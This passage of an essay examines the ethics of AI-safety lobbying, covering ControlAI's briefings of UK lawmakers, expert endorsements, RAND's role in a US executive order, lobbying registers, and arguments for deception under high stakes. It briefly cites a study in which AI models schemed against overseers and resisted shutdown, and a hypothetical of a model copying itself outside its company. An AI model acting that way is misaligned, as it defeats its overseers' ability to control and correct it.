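The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas drew a related distinction in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). In communicative action, people try to reach agreement based on reasons they find good. The speaker implies that what she says is true, appropriate and sincere, and she owes the listener an answer if he challenges any of this. In strategic action, the speaker tries to bring about a result, and the listener's reasoning matters to her only because it might help or hinder her. Strategic action can be open, as when a union threatens to strike. It is concealed when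 the speaker appears to seek agreement but has an aim she couldn't admit without defeating it.

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* aims to inform everyone in the democratic process, from legislators to journalists, and "convince them to take a stance". Wanting to convince people is compatible with respecting their reasoning, since otherwise no campaigner could respect anyone's. A better test of respect is whether the speaker would accept a refusal from someone who had understood her reasons and found them weak.

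Political theorists have adapted the ideal to ordinary politics, where speakers appeal to feelings and character as well as evidence. In a 2009 article, Simone Chambers distinguished deliberative rhetoric, which makes people think harder about a question, from plebiscitary rhetoric, which only wins their support. Bryan Garsten defends rhetoric more fully in *Saving Persuasion* (2006). He thinks people judge from their existing opinions and feelings, so a persuader has to start there. She panders if she only repeats what her listeners think, and manipulates them if she moves them without engaging their judgement. So an adviser who knows that an MP has worked on climate treaties can begin with treaties, as long as she then gives him an argument to judge.

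### A ControlAI briefing, step by step

Campaigners rarely describe their private meetings in detail, but García Martínez (2025) does in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She is a policy adviser at ControlAI who briefed over 70 members of the British Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague.

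She estimates that 80 to 85 percent of her listeners were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of whom worked mostly on constituency problems, and some members of the House of Lords had no staff. Several people told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

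She first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to people she had no connection with. She followed up "relentlessly" and asked those she met for introductions. A briefing took about 45 minutes.

García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction. The parliamentarian would ask how, and she doesn't think an adviser from a campaign group has the authority to answer convincingly on her own. Instead, she quotes the one-sentence 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and points out the heads of the big AI companies. Some parliamentarians remark that even Bill Gates signed. If parliamentarians seem uneasy, she tells them that she felt the same and asked herself what was worrying the signatories.

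Then she explains the danger. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but AI systems learn from data, and even their makers barely understand how they work. On loss of control, she cites an international scientific report and a speech by a British technology secretary. She describes a 2024 study by the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which AI models schemed against the people overseeing them. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before anyone uses them. According to a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, 87 percent of the British public want AI developers to do the same. She brings parliamentarians press articles, which they often ask to keep, and asks them to support the campaign publicly.

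| Step | What it relies on | What the parliamentarian needs in order to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Cold emails and follow-up | Persistence | Who ControlAI is and what it wants |
| List of eminent signatories | Authority | Who disagrees, and how many declined to sign |
| Minister's speech and scientific report | Authority, though the report also gives reasons | The report |
| Poll and press articles | Public opinion | The questions asked, and articles by critics |
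| Comparison with other industries | Reasons | How AI differs from a bridge |
| Scheming study | Reasons | What the testers told the models to do |
| Names, smiles and conversation | Rapport | Nothing, if the arguments could persuade without it |
| Request for public support | All of the above | Time |

The comparison with other industries engages the listener's judgement most. García Martínez sets it out as premises and a conclusion, and says which of them an opponent would have to dispute. A sceptical MP could then find a real disagreement by himself. He could reply that engineers know how to test a bridge, but nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable AI system is safe, so demanding proof might amount to a ban.

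The scheming study is public, so anyone can check it and see that, in most of the tests, the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal above everything else. García Martínez often refers to an article in *The Times* about this research, whose headline says that ChatGPT "tried to stop itself from being shut down". An MP who read only the headline would not know that the researchers' instructions had encouraged this behaviour.

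Rapport conveys no information about AI, but it is harmless if it only makes a conversation easier. García Martínez takes some of her advice on rapport from Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, though she thinks charm isn't enough and that policymakers should understand the issue. She also says they deserve the truth, including about extinction. Her method of improving the pitch deserves more caution. She notices when parliamentarians write something down, keeps about 80 percent of the pitch the same and experiments with the rest. Like formal message testing, this informal version favors whatever gets a response, which may not be what the listener most needs to know.

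### When a list of experts is good evidence

People who can't assess a technical argument have to rely on someone who can, so appealing to authority isn't wrong in itself. In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that laypeople look at how well experts answer one another, how many others agree, what interests they have and how often they have been right before. He added that more experts provide little extra evidence if they only repeat someone else's judgement. Doctors who say that smoking causes cancer easily meet these criteria.

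The 2023 signatories do less well. Hinton and Bengio understand how neural networks learn as well as anyone alive. Hinton and Demis Hassabis won their 2024 Nobel Prizes for work on AI, so the prizes are relevant. But nobody has a record of correctly predicting extinctions, and other experts disagree. Gates adds more fame than expertise. So the list can show an MP that competent people take the danger seriously, but not how large the danger is. García Martínez uses the list mainly to show that the subject deserves the rest of the meeting, which is fair, but the names alone are not a good enough reason for an MP to support the campaign.

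The list doesn't show who disagreed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has publicly ridiculed the fear of extinction. The list also doesn't show how many people the organisers asked. If they had asked 400 experts, 350 signatures would mean that nearly everyone agreed, but if they had asked 4,000, the same names would be a small minority. Even the number asked wouldn't show how many disagreed, because some people would have declined for other reasons, such as a dislike of open letters.

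A briefer could partly make up for this by printing the main results of the AI Impacts survey, including its response rate, under the list of names.

When parliamentarians suspect company heads of hype, García Martínez answers that Hinton quit Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. That is a good reply to doubts about their sincerity, but it doesn't show that their warnings are accurate.

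### What the supporters' signatures show

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the campaign publicly. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that staffers and MPs had expected nobody to sign a statement that mentioned extinction. The experts who had advised Alfour had expected the same.

By February 2026, 112 UK lawmakers supported the campaign. A critic counted about 35 MPs among them, out of 650 in the House of Commons. The others sat in the House of Lords or the devolved legislatures. The critic also searched for public remarks on AI by five of these MPs and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. That month, 33 MPs had backed a parliamentary motion on chatbots, so support from 35 was not obviously impressive.

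The campaign had grown to 125 supporters by May 2026, according to a comparison with eight other British campaigns by lgonza and a co-writer. Ninety-three of the supporters were at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, which would mean that roughly 7 percent of MPs supported the campaign. Nearly half of the politicians who had a briefing before deciding went on to sign. The writers conclude that ControlAI deserves more money. They belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, but they disclose the connection and ask for criticism.

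These rates cover only people who agreed to a meeting, who may have been more open to the message than their colleagues. The rise from a third to nearly a half might also have little to do with better arguments. García Martínez says the first few supporters were the hardest to win. After forty or fifty had signed up, supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. By Goldman's reasoning, the hundredth signature is therefore weaker evidence of an independent assessment than the tenth.

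The statement also commits its supporters to slightly less than ControlAI's plan suggests when it describes them as "recognizing extinction risks from AI". On extinction, the statement says only that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk should be a global priority, which is true whatever one thinks of the risk. It directly asserts that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

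ControlAI's head, posting as Andrea (2026), writes that its staff often meet lawmakers who have never heard of the risks of superintelligence "and walk out with them supporting our campaign". He presents this as a success, but it is the least respectful part of the process. Someone who learns about a danger and endorses a public statement about it within 45 minutes has had no time to hear a critic. García Martínez gives eight articles as examples of what she hands out, and all of them contain warnings. The technology firms that lobby the same MPs talk about benefits, so they may never have answered the argument about extinction. ControlAI could leave a good article by a sceptic and ask for a decision a week later. It would probably lose some signatures, but the remaining ones would be more meaningful.

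Lawmakers seem able to refuse, since about half of them did not sign after a meeting, and they could also refuse the next request. ControlAI's statement asks for regulation, but the group wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, and García Martínez says that it turned to the case for a ban as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. This resembles the sales technique of getting a small commitment before asking for a larger one. In ControlAI's favour, its published plan already listed a ban when the campaign had just over twenty supporters. However, García Martínez's 2025 account doesn't mention telling parliamentarians about the plan, and few of them had staff who could look it up.

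The larger request came in September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government declined, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The letter had fewer signatories than the milder statement, which 93 people at Westminster had backed by May, though some who signed the letter may not have backed the statement. This suggests that at least some supporters of regulation did not simply follow ControlAI in calling for a ban.

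A better sign that a briefing engaged someone's judgement is that she can argue the case in her own words and depart from the briefer's argument. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign with ControlAI, wants more than guardrails on superintelligence. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that Britain depends completely on American and Chinese models and should invest heavily in its own. Another supporter, the former defence secretary Des Browne, argues from the interests of states. Browne (2026) writes that no government gains from a technology that nobody can control. Philip Hunt, also a Labour peer, relies more on authority. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he cites the head of MI5, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, among others. His readers can look up all of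 these sources, but most of them support the same side.

### RAND and the executive order

ControlAI tells legislators that it is campaigning, but a research organisation with a reputation for neutrality can influence policy much more quietly. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an order on safe AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Among other things, it required companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests to the government.

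That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for the section containing those requirements. RAND replied that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and has since said that its president, Jason Matheny, had no role in crafting the order. But the Washington Examiner found that, shortly before Biden signed the order, Matheny had told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" a "key executive action expected from the White House next week". Both accounts can be true, since RAND's work could have shaped the order without Matheny helping to craft it.

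The following September, Ted Cruz (2024), the most senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding a full account. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk, and that Matheny sat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. The letter is highly partisan. It treats the order as a way to spy on Americans and restrict their speech, and its account of the drafting comes from Politico.

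However, one fact in the letter helps RAND. Cruz says the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The official was Jeff Alstott, who had asked congressional staffers that spring to keep his licensing plan off the public internet. He made these recommendations at a public hearing, so anyone who followed it knew what RAND wanted six weeks before Biden signed the order. They didn't know that RAND was helping with the drafting, or whether the drafts included anything Alstott had left out of his testimony.

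Secret drafting does more harm with an executive order than with a bill. ControlAI helped write Sobel's bill, but opponents can still read and attack it before Parliament votes. An executive order can take effect when the president signs it, with no required public comment period. RAND's advice may have been excellent, and RAND probably respected the reasoning of White House officials, since they could check the advice and refuse it. But the companies and citizens affected by the order had no such chance. RAND could at least have published its drafts once the order was out.

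Opponents of regulation have similar access. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, were central to persuading Donald Trump in May 2026 not to sign an order on AI. When private lobbying stops an order, the public may have no final text to examine.

### What lobbying registers record

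Britain's statutory lobbying register covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. A company or campaign group that uses its own staff doesn't have to join. Government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, with brief descriptions of the subject. From these records, lgonza and the co-writer counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, industry representatives outnumbered all others by almost nine to one.

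MPs don't have to disclose their meetings, so these records contain almost nothing about ControlAI's main activity. People know about it because ControlAI publicises it. ControlAI says it has also briefed the prime minister's office, and its *Campaign Statement* says it presented a full draft bill there. Scotland's stricter register covers face-to-face lobbying of members of its parliament by paid staff, but it exempts most organisations with fewer than ten full-time employees. ControlAI had between nine and fifteen in this period.

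US lobbyists must name their clients and report each quarter which subjects they lobbied on and which chambers or agencies they contacted. García Martínez can therefore quote a count of 299 federal lobbyists employed by Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. But lobbyists don't have to report which legislators or staffers they met, or when. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying doesn't count as that client's lobbyist. A written answer to an official's request for specific information isn't a lobbying contact either, so a think tank that supplies text because the White House asked for it may have nothing to report. Fellows placed in congressional offices don't appear in the register either, because they work for the legislator.

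The European Union asks for more disclosure. Organisations on its register declare what they spend on lobbying and which laws they are trying to influence. Commissioners and senior officials publish their meetings with lobbyists, and since 2023 all members of the European Parliament have had to do the same. If ControlAI briefed a member, there should be a dated entry naming that member. The system is weaker on national governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, and it relies on politicians to record their own meetings.

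None of these registers records what anyone said. In 2023, *Time* magazine used freedom of information requests to obtain a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. The EU's planned AI law placed strict duties on high-risk systems. By the time *Time* published this, Altman was travelling the world calling for AI regulation. People who heard only his speeches wouldn't have known which rules his company was resisting.

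### Whether privacy is the problem

Recording every meeting would have drawbacks. Parliamentarians told García Martínez that they welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions", and an MP might be unwilling to ask on camera what a language model is. Chambers discussed this trade-off in a 2004 article about deliberation behind closed doors. Speakers can be more candid in private because they are less tempted to play to the crowd, but they can also rely on reasons that suit only the people in the room, since nobody else is there to object.

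A speaker may therefore brief people privately, but she does wrong when she uses privacy to say things she would not be willing to say or defend in public. García Martínez's own rule is similar: "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." She points out that an advocate who changes her message to please one party will lose people's trust when they notice. Her rule also suits politicians, who will have to explain their support to journalists and constituents. But a lobbyist could tell an MP only repeatable things and still leave out what he told a minister, so outsiders also need to compare what different audiences hear.

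ControlAI does fairly well by this standard. It publishes its aims, its statement and much of its method. ControlAI reports on its US work page that it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff on the need to prohibit superintelligence globally. Miotti makes the same demand to the general public in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, and says the group has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties.

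Nearly all of this evidence comes from ControlAI, which is unlikely to publicise its worst meetings. It could give outsiders more to check by publishing the exact materials it leaves with lawmakers, along with the date and office of each briefing, without repeating anything the lawmakers said. AI companies could do the same. If OpenAI had published its paper when sending it to the EU, nobody would have needed a freedom of information request to read it.

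## Whether high stakes or ruthless opponents lower the standard

An advocate might accept honesty as the right standard for ordinary politics but think AI is an exception. She could say that the stakes are too high for scruples, or that her opponents have none and will beat anyone who has them. People on either side of the dispute can make both excuses.

### When the possible loss is enormous

The argument from high stakes goes like this:

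1. If advanced AI causes a catastrophe, the loss will be enormous.
2. A stronger message makes it likelier that people will prevent the catastrophe.
3. So a misleading message is justified if it is stronger than an honest one.

Someone who opposes regulating AI companies could likewise argue that slower progress would lead to millions of deaths that new medicines might have prevented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes a Victorian version of this reasoning from Anthony Trollope's novel *The Way We Live Now*, in which Lady Carbury excuses a swindler because he may "create a new world in which millions will be rich and happy".

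The conclusion follows only if a misleading message makes prevention more likely, and it may not, because people sometimes find out they were misled. In an invented example, a safety group can defend its bill with a candid message or an exaggerated one. The candid message wins with probability 0.30, while the exaggerated one wins with probability 0.40 if nobody exposes it and 0.10 if somebody does. If the chance of exposure is *q*, the exaggerated message wins with probability 0.40(1 − *q*) + 0.10*q* = 0.40 − 0.30*q*.

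| Chance of exposure | Exaggerated message wins | Candid message wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| One third | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The exaggeration gains ten percentage points when it survives and loses twenty when it fails, so it has to survive at least twice as often as it fails. The two messages therefore break even when the chance of failure is one third.

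This calculation leaves out the size of the catastrophe because it multiplies the value of winning equally for both messages and so doesn't change which one is better. At a 50 percent chance of exposure, exaggerating lowers the group's chance of winning by five percentage points, and that loss matters more the worse the catastrophe would be.

Advocates may also underestimate the chance that their exaggerations will be exposed. Their opponents pay people to look for mistakes, former employees talk, and a campaign sends out many messages. If each exaggeration independently has a 10 percent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of four will be exposed is about 34 percent, and one may be enough to discredit the rest.

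The calculation leaves out the effect on other speakers. Suppose exposure would also cut an honest group's chance of passing a separate bill from 0.30 to 0.20. If both bills count equally, the break-even chance of exposure falls from one third to one quarter. The group that exaggerated might never notice this harm, since it falls on someone else.

It also leaves out the chance that the group is wrong about its own bill. Candid messages help legislators judge a bill, so they should work better for good bills than for bad ones. Suppose the bill is equally likely to be good or bad. With a candid message, it passes with probability 0.40 if it is good and 0.20 if it is bad, which still averages 0.30. With an exaggeration that nobody exposes, it passes with probability 0.40 either way, so the exaggeration adds nothing if the bill is good and doubles its chance of passing if it is bad. Real cases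 would be less neat, but misleading people always makes them less able to stop a mistake.

### If nobody would find out

Some exaggerations stay hidden. For someone who judges acts only by their consequences, as Sidgwick did, a lie that prevented a catastrophe and stayed hidden could be right.

In *Lying*, the philosopher Sissela Bok (1999) starts from a presumption against lying, and not all of her reasons depend on the lie being discovered. She points out that liars judge their lies from their own perspective, in which their good intentions are easy to see, and asks them to consider how the lie would look to the person deceived. A union leader who supports a bill because of an invented statistic has lost the chance to make her own decision, even if she never learns that the number was false.

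Bok also treats liars as free riders who benefit from the trust that other people maintain by telling the truth. In a passage quoted by The Ethical Spectacle, she imagines a society in which nobody can tell truthful messages from deceptive ones, so people ignore even a warning that a well is poisoned. One hidden lie wouldn't cause this, but advocates who allow themselves to lie can hardly deny the same permission to everyone else who thinks the stakes are high.

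According to EBSCO's summary, she agrees that some circumstances might warrant a lie, but thinks that the more complex an act is, the harder it is to compare its consequences with those of the alternatives. When a murderer asks where his intended victim has gone, there is one listener and the result of telling the truth is fairly obvious. The results of a lie about AI would be harder to predict, because it would have to influence voters, legislators, companies and foreign governments before it prevented anything.

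Michael Walzer offers advocates a more tempting defence, because he thinks politicians are sometimes right to do wrong. In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) describes a decent candidate who can win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest ward boss. Walzer hopes the candidate will make the deal, but thinks he would then be guilty of a real wrong, because the rule against such deals still holds even when he has good reason to break it. The philosopher Kai Nielsen calls this a conceptual confusion. He thinks someone who chooses the lesser of two evils does nothing wrong, and may feel guilty without being guilty.

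The disagreement matters in practice because an advocate who thinks she has done nothing wrong has little reason to own up afterwards. Walzer wants more than private remorse, because leaders who only suffer inwardly decide their own punishment. He thinks they should accept a definite penalty for a definite wrong. An advocate can't accept a penalty for an exaggeration she keeps secret, so Walzer's argument gives little support to a lie that works only if nobody ever learns of it.

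According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walzer later came to think that only something like a "supreme emergency", in which a whole community may perish, could justify dirty hands. His example was the bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory was a real prospect. He condemned the later bombing, although the war was still going on. Extinction would clearly be bad enough to qualify, but it is much less clear that a danger of uncertain date, whose likelihood experts dispute, resembles Britain's position in 1940. Campaigners who can still speak freely to voters and legislators also have other ways to fight the danger.

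### What candour costs

The argument from high stakes depends on honest messages being less effective. Experiments on vaccines and official statistics suggest that they sometimes are, but less often than many communicators fear.

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, ran preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people, about half American and half Danish. Some read vague, reassuring information about a vaccine, and others read a frank account of its good or bad features. Frankness about the bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

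So candour had an immediate drawback, as someone tempted to mislead people would expect, but evasion brought no benefit. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen also told his university that hesitancy caused by frank information is "reason-based", so officials can still answer it. His experiments compared candour with vagueness and didn't test exaggeration, so they are more relevant to advisers who play down their fears than to campaigners who inflate them.

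Communicators can regain some of the support they lose through openness by adding honest context. In a trial with 8,998 Americans and Britons, *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* found that writing "very low risk" beside the figure for a side effect raised willingness to take the vaccine by 3.0 percentage points. Comparing the risk with deaths in motor accidents raised willingness by 2.4 points.

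Speakers who admit uncertainty seem to lose little trust if they are precise about it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also read that the number could be anywhere from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across all four experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21.

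The researchers then changed a real article on the BBC News website so that some readers saw only an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent and others also saw a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent. Among the 1,531 who answered questions, those who saw the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it, and the statisticians, about as much as the others. In a larger experiment on COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 people, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues again found that a range might slightly reduce trust in the number but not in its source (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023).

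Statisticians calculate the range for unemployment by an accepted method, while the range for extinction comes from people disagreeing about the future. Readers might also react very differently to a range that wide, so a campaigner who says "estimates run from 2 to 70 percent" may not keep more of their trust than one who says "nobody really knows".

Speakers can also mislead people by overstating uncertainty. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment on official American wording about vaccines, which had 2,989 participants (LISAvienna). The newer wording stressed that scientists could not rule out a link with harm. People who read it thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to have them, although scientists broadly agree on the question. An industry group that answered every warning about AI with "the science is unsettled" might affect legislators similarly,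 though it would have a better case because experts do disagree about extinction.

Scientists who advocate policies also fear for their credibility. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2014 experiment in which over 1,200 American adults read the biography of an invented climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. The posts ranged from plain information to support for particular policies. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and not when he supported limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, so the cause was probably the particular policy rather than advocacy in general. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, by one of the researchers, concludes that Americans have "at least some tolerance" for advocacy by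 scientists. But participants read only a single post by a stranger, so the experiment can't show what happens to a scientist who campaigns for years.

These experiments make open advocacy look safer than its critics suppose, but they don't provide the numbers for the invented example. To get those numbers, researchers would have to show people an exaggerated warning about AI, tell some of them it was exaggerated, and then measure support for the same bill.

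### Official advice on masks in 2020

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said that masks were "NOT effective" in preventing the general public from catching the coronavirus, but that communities would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them. In early April the government began recommending cloth face coverings for everyone. That June Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, said that one reason for the earlier advice had been concern about the shortage of masks for health workers.

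Critics took this as an admission that officials had lied for the public good. Defenders reply that officials had little evidence in February that masks protected healthy people in everyday life, and learned only later how often people without symptoms spread the virus. Both accounts could be partly right. A nurse who spends all day with infected patients may well benefit more from a mask than a shopper, so Adams's two claims don't contradict each other. But "not effective" is a much stronger claim than "we don't have good evidence that they help", and the shortage gave officials a motive to prefer the stronger one.

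Officials could have said that masks might help a little, that nobody knew how much, and that nurses needed them more. Some people would have ignored this and bought masks anyway. If officials did understate the benefits, masks were an unusually bad subject to mislead people about, because officials would have to contradict themselves once there were enough for everyone, and would then almost certainly be found out. An AI policy group that plays down its fears now and plans to speak plainly once politicians are ready runs the same risk.

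No one can say how much the mask advice reduced trust, because so many other things happened during the pandemic. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 percent said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61 percent of those felt that key information had been missing. Both figures rely on people's own explanations of their doubts.

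### Warnings that look like false alarms

Honest speakers, too, can lose credibility if they warn of a catastrophe that doesn't come. Some people who fear extinction from AI worry that the warnings of 2023 succeeded too early. If the danger is still decades away, the public may remember a panic that came to nothing and stop listening when the risk becomes acute. Critics can already point out that companies ignored the pause letter and built models far more powerful than GPT-4 without causing a catastrophe. The letter never predicted that the next model would cause one, but many people will remember it as though it had.

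It is plausible that few people will decide AI risk was never important, because AI keeps becoming more capable and causing new problems. But people who use AI every day without coming to harm may conclude that the fears were silly.

The higher the probability a speaker gave to a catastrophe that didn't happen, the more credibility she should lose. Suppose a listener thinks a campaigner and a sceptic are equally likely to be right about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the sceptic puts it at 0.1 percent. If 2030 passes safely, the listener should give the campaigner about a 47 percent chance of being the one who was right if she had said 10 percent, but only about 9 percent if she had said 90 percent. Campaigners who believe 90 percent should say so and accept the consequences, but someone who believes 10 percent and talks as though disaster were certain wastes credibility she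 will need in 2031.

Stating uncertainty in advance may also help with real audiences. In December 2020 Stedtnitz and co-authors gave 2,165 people figures for the safety and effectiveness of a hypothetical vaccine, in some cases with a margin of error. The margin didn't reduce people's belief in the figures or their willingness to take the vaccine. When the results then turned out worse than expected but within the margin, having stated it partly protected people's confidence in the vaccine. The parallel with campaigning is loose, because the bad news in the study was a disappointing vaccine, while the awkward outcome for a campaigner would be a catastrophe that never happened.

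Even an accurate warning might look false afterwards if people act on it. Programmers spent years fixing computers that would have misread dates in the year 2000, very little went wrong that January, and many people decided there had never been a problem. If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, nobody will be able to prove that the restrictions prevented one.

### When opponents don't play fair

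The excuse from competition is that honest speakers lose to richer and less scrupulous rivals, so anyone who cares about the outcome has to fight the way those rivals do. Walzer reports a similar belief that politicians have to hustle and lie because "it is the others who set the terms of the competition".

Matching an opponent's effort is different from matching its deceptions. A safety group facing an opponent with tens of millions of dollars can try to raise as much, buy as many advertisements, hire better film-makers and answer every attack within the hour. None of this gives anyone a false belief. If the opponent falsely claims that a bill would ban chatbots from schools, the group can run forceful advertisements saying that the claim is false. It shouldn't respond by inventing a claim that the opponent's donors want to replace every teacher.

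Self-defence doesn't justify answering a ruthless opponent with a lie, because the lie would deceive voters, who haven't attacked anyone. Bok has separate chapters on lying to liars and lying to enemies, but a voter listening to two campaigns is usually neither a liar nor an enemy.

The excuse does describe a real trap. Suppose two groups each win half the time if both are honest. If only one exaggerates, it wins 60 percent of the time. If both exaggerate, each still wins half the time, but voters know less than if both had been honest. Each group does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, so appeals to conscience may not be enough. But an honest group can make its rival's exaggerations less effective by exposing them. With the probabilities in the earlier example, exaggerating no longer helps once the chance of exposure passes one third.

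Honest speakers may also be at less of a disadvantage than they fear. In a 2021 trial described by The Communication Initiative, 2,928 British adults read one of three messages about COVID-19 vaccines. One was persuasive and based on the health service's website. The balanced approach gave benefits and harms, stated the uncertainties and answered common misconceptions in advance. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that balance didn't make the message less trustworthy, and that people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine trusted the balanced version slightly more. The trial measured trust, not votes, but a campaign needs those people if it hopes to do more than rouse its supporters.

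Advocates who want to match a rival also have to be right about what the rival does, and each side mostly hears about the other's worst behaviour. Public First Action could not justify hiding its donors by pointing to Leading the Future, because Leading the Future's main super PAC discloses its donors. If each side copied the worst it had heard about the other, standards would keep falling even if half the stories were untrue.

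Exaggeration also changes what words mean. If every group calls its issue an existential threat, a speaker who describes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe as "a serious risk" may leave people thinking the chance is small. She can reasonably use stronger language to convey what she believes, but numbers are safer because some listeners will not know how much to discount the adjectives.

Finally, safety groups ask people to trust their judgement about a danger that most people can't assess. Walzer's candidate hesitates over the corrupt deal partly because some supporters back him as a man who wouldn't make it. A safety group has supporters like that too, and if it were caught lying, it would probably lose more support than an industry lobby that nobody expected to be honest. That is unfair, but it makes copying the lobby's tactics riskier for the safety group.

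### What an emergency may change

An emergency can change how urgently advocates speak, their tone and the order in which they raise things, but it doesn't allow them to claim evidence they don't have. Someone who smells smoke in a theatre can shout before she knows where it comes from, and needn't begin with the chance that the cause is harmless, but she can't say she has seen flames if she has only smelled smoke.

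Suppose new evidence persuaded the open group that a particular model might escape human control within weeks. Its staff could cancel their meetings about jobs, call every legislator, say they were frightened and ask for a decision by Friday. They would still have to say how sure they were and what they wanted. They would also need to be more careful with the facts than usual, because a legislator who has to decide by Friday has less time to hear from anyone who disagrees.

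The best candidate for a real exception is a lie to one person who can stop an immediate danger. An engineer at an AI company might see a model copying itself to computers outside the building. The night manager can cut the connection but won't do it without the chief executive's approval, and the chief executive isn't answering. The engineer explains what she sees, but the manager still refuses, so she lies and tells him the approval has come through. He cuts the connection, and the company loses a few hours' work. She immediately tells everyone what she did and offers to resign.

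Many people would think she was right to lie, and Walzer could add that she was right to offer to resign. She could see the danger herself, had tried the truth first, and caused a delay that the company could reverse once it learned the facts. Public campaigns rarely have any of these features. They last for months, which leaves time for honest argument, and they seek laws that bind millions of people and are hard to undo. A campaigner who admitted lying soon after the vote would probably lose the law.

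The case becomes harder if the vote is tonight, one undecided legislator will settle it, and the campaigner is certain that everyone will die if the bill fails. If she really knew that, it would be difficult to condemn her for lying to him. But other informed people put the chance of catastrophe at a few percent, and deceiving the legislator would keep him from considering whether they might be right.
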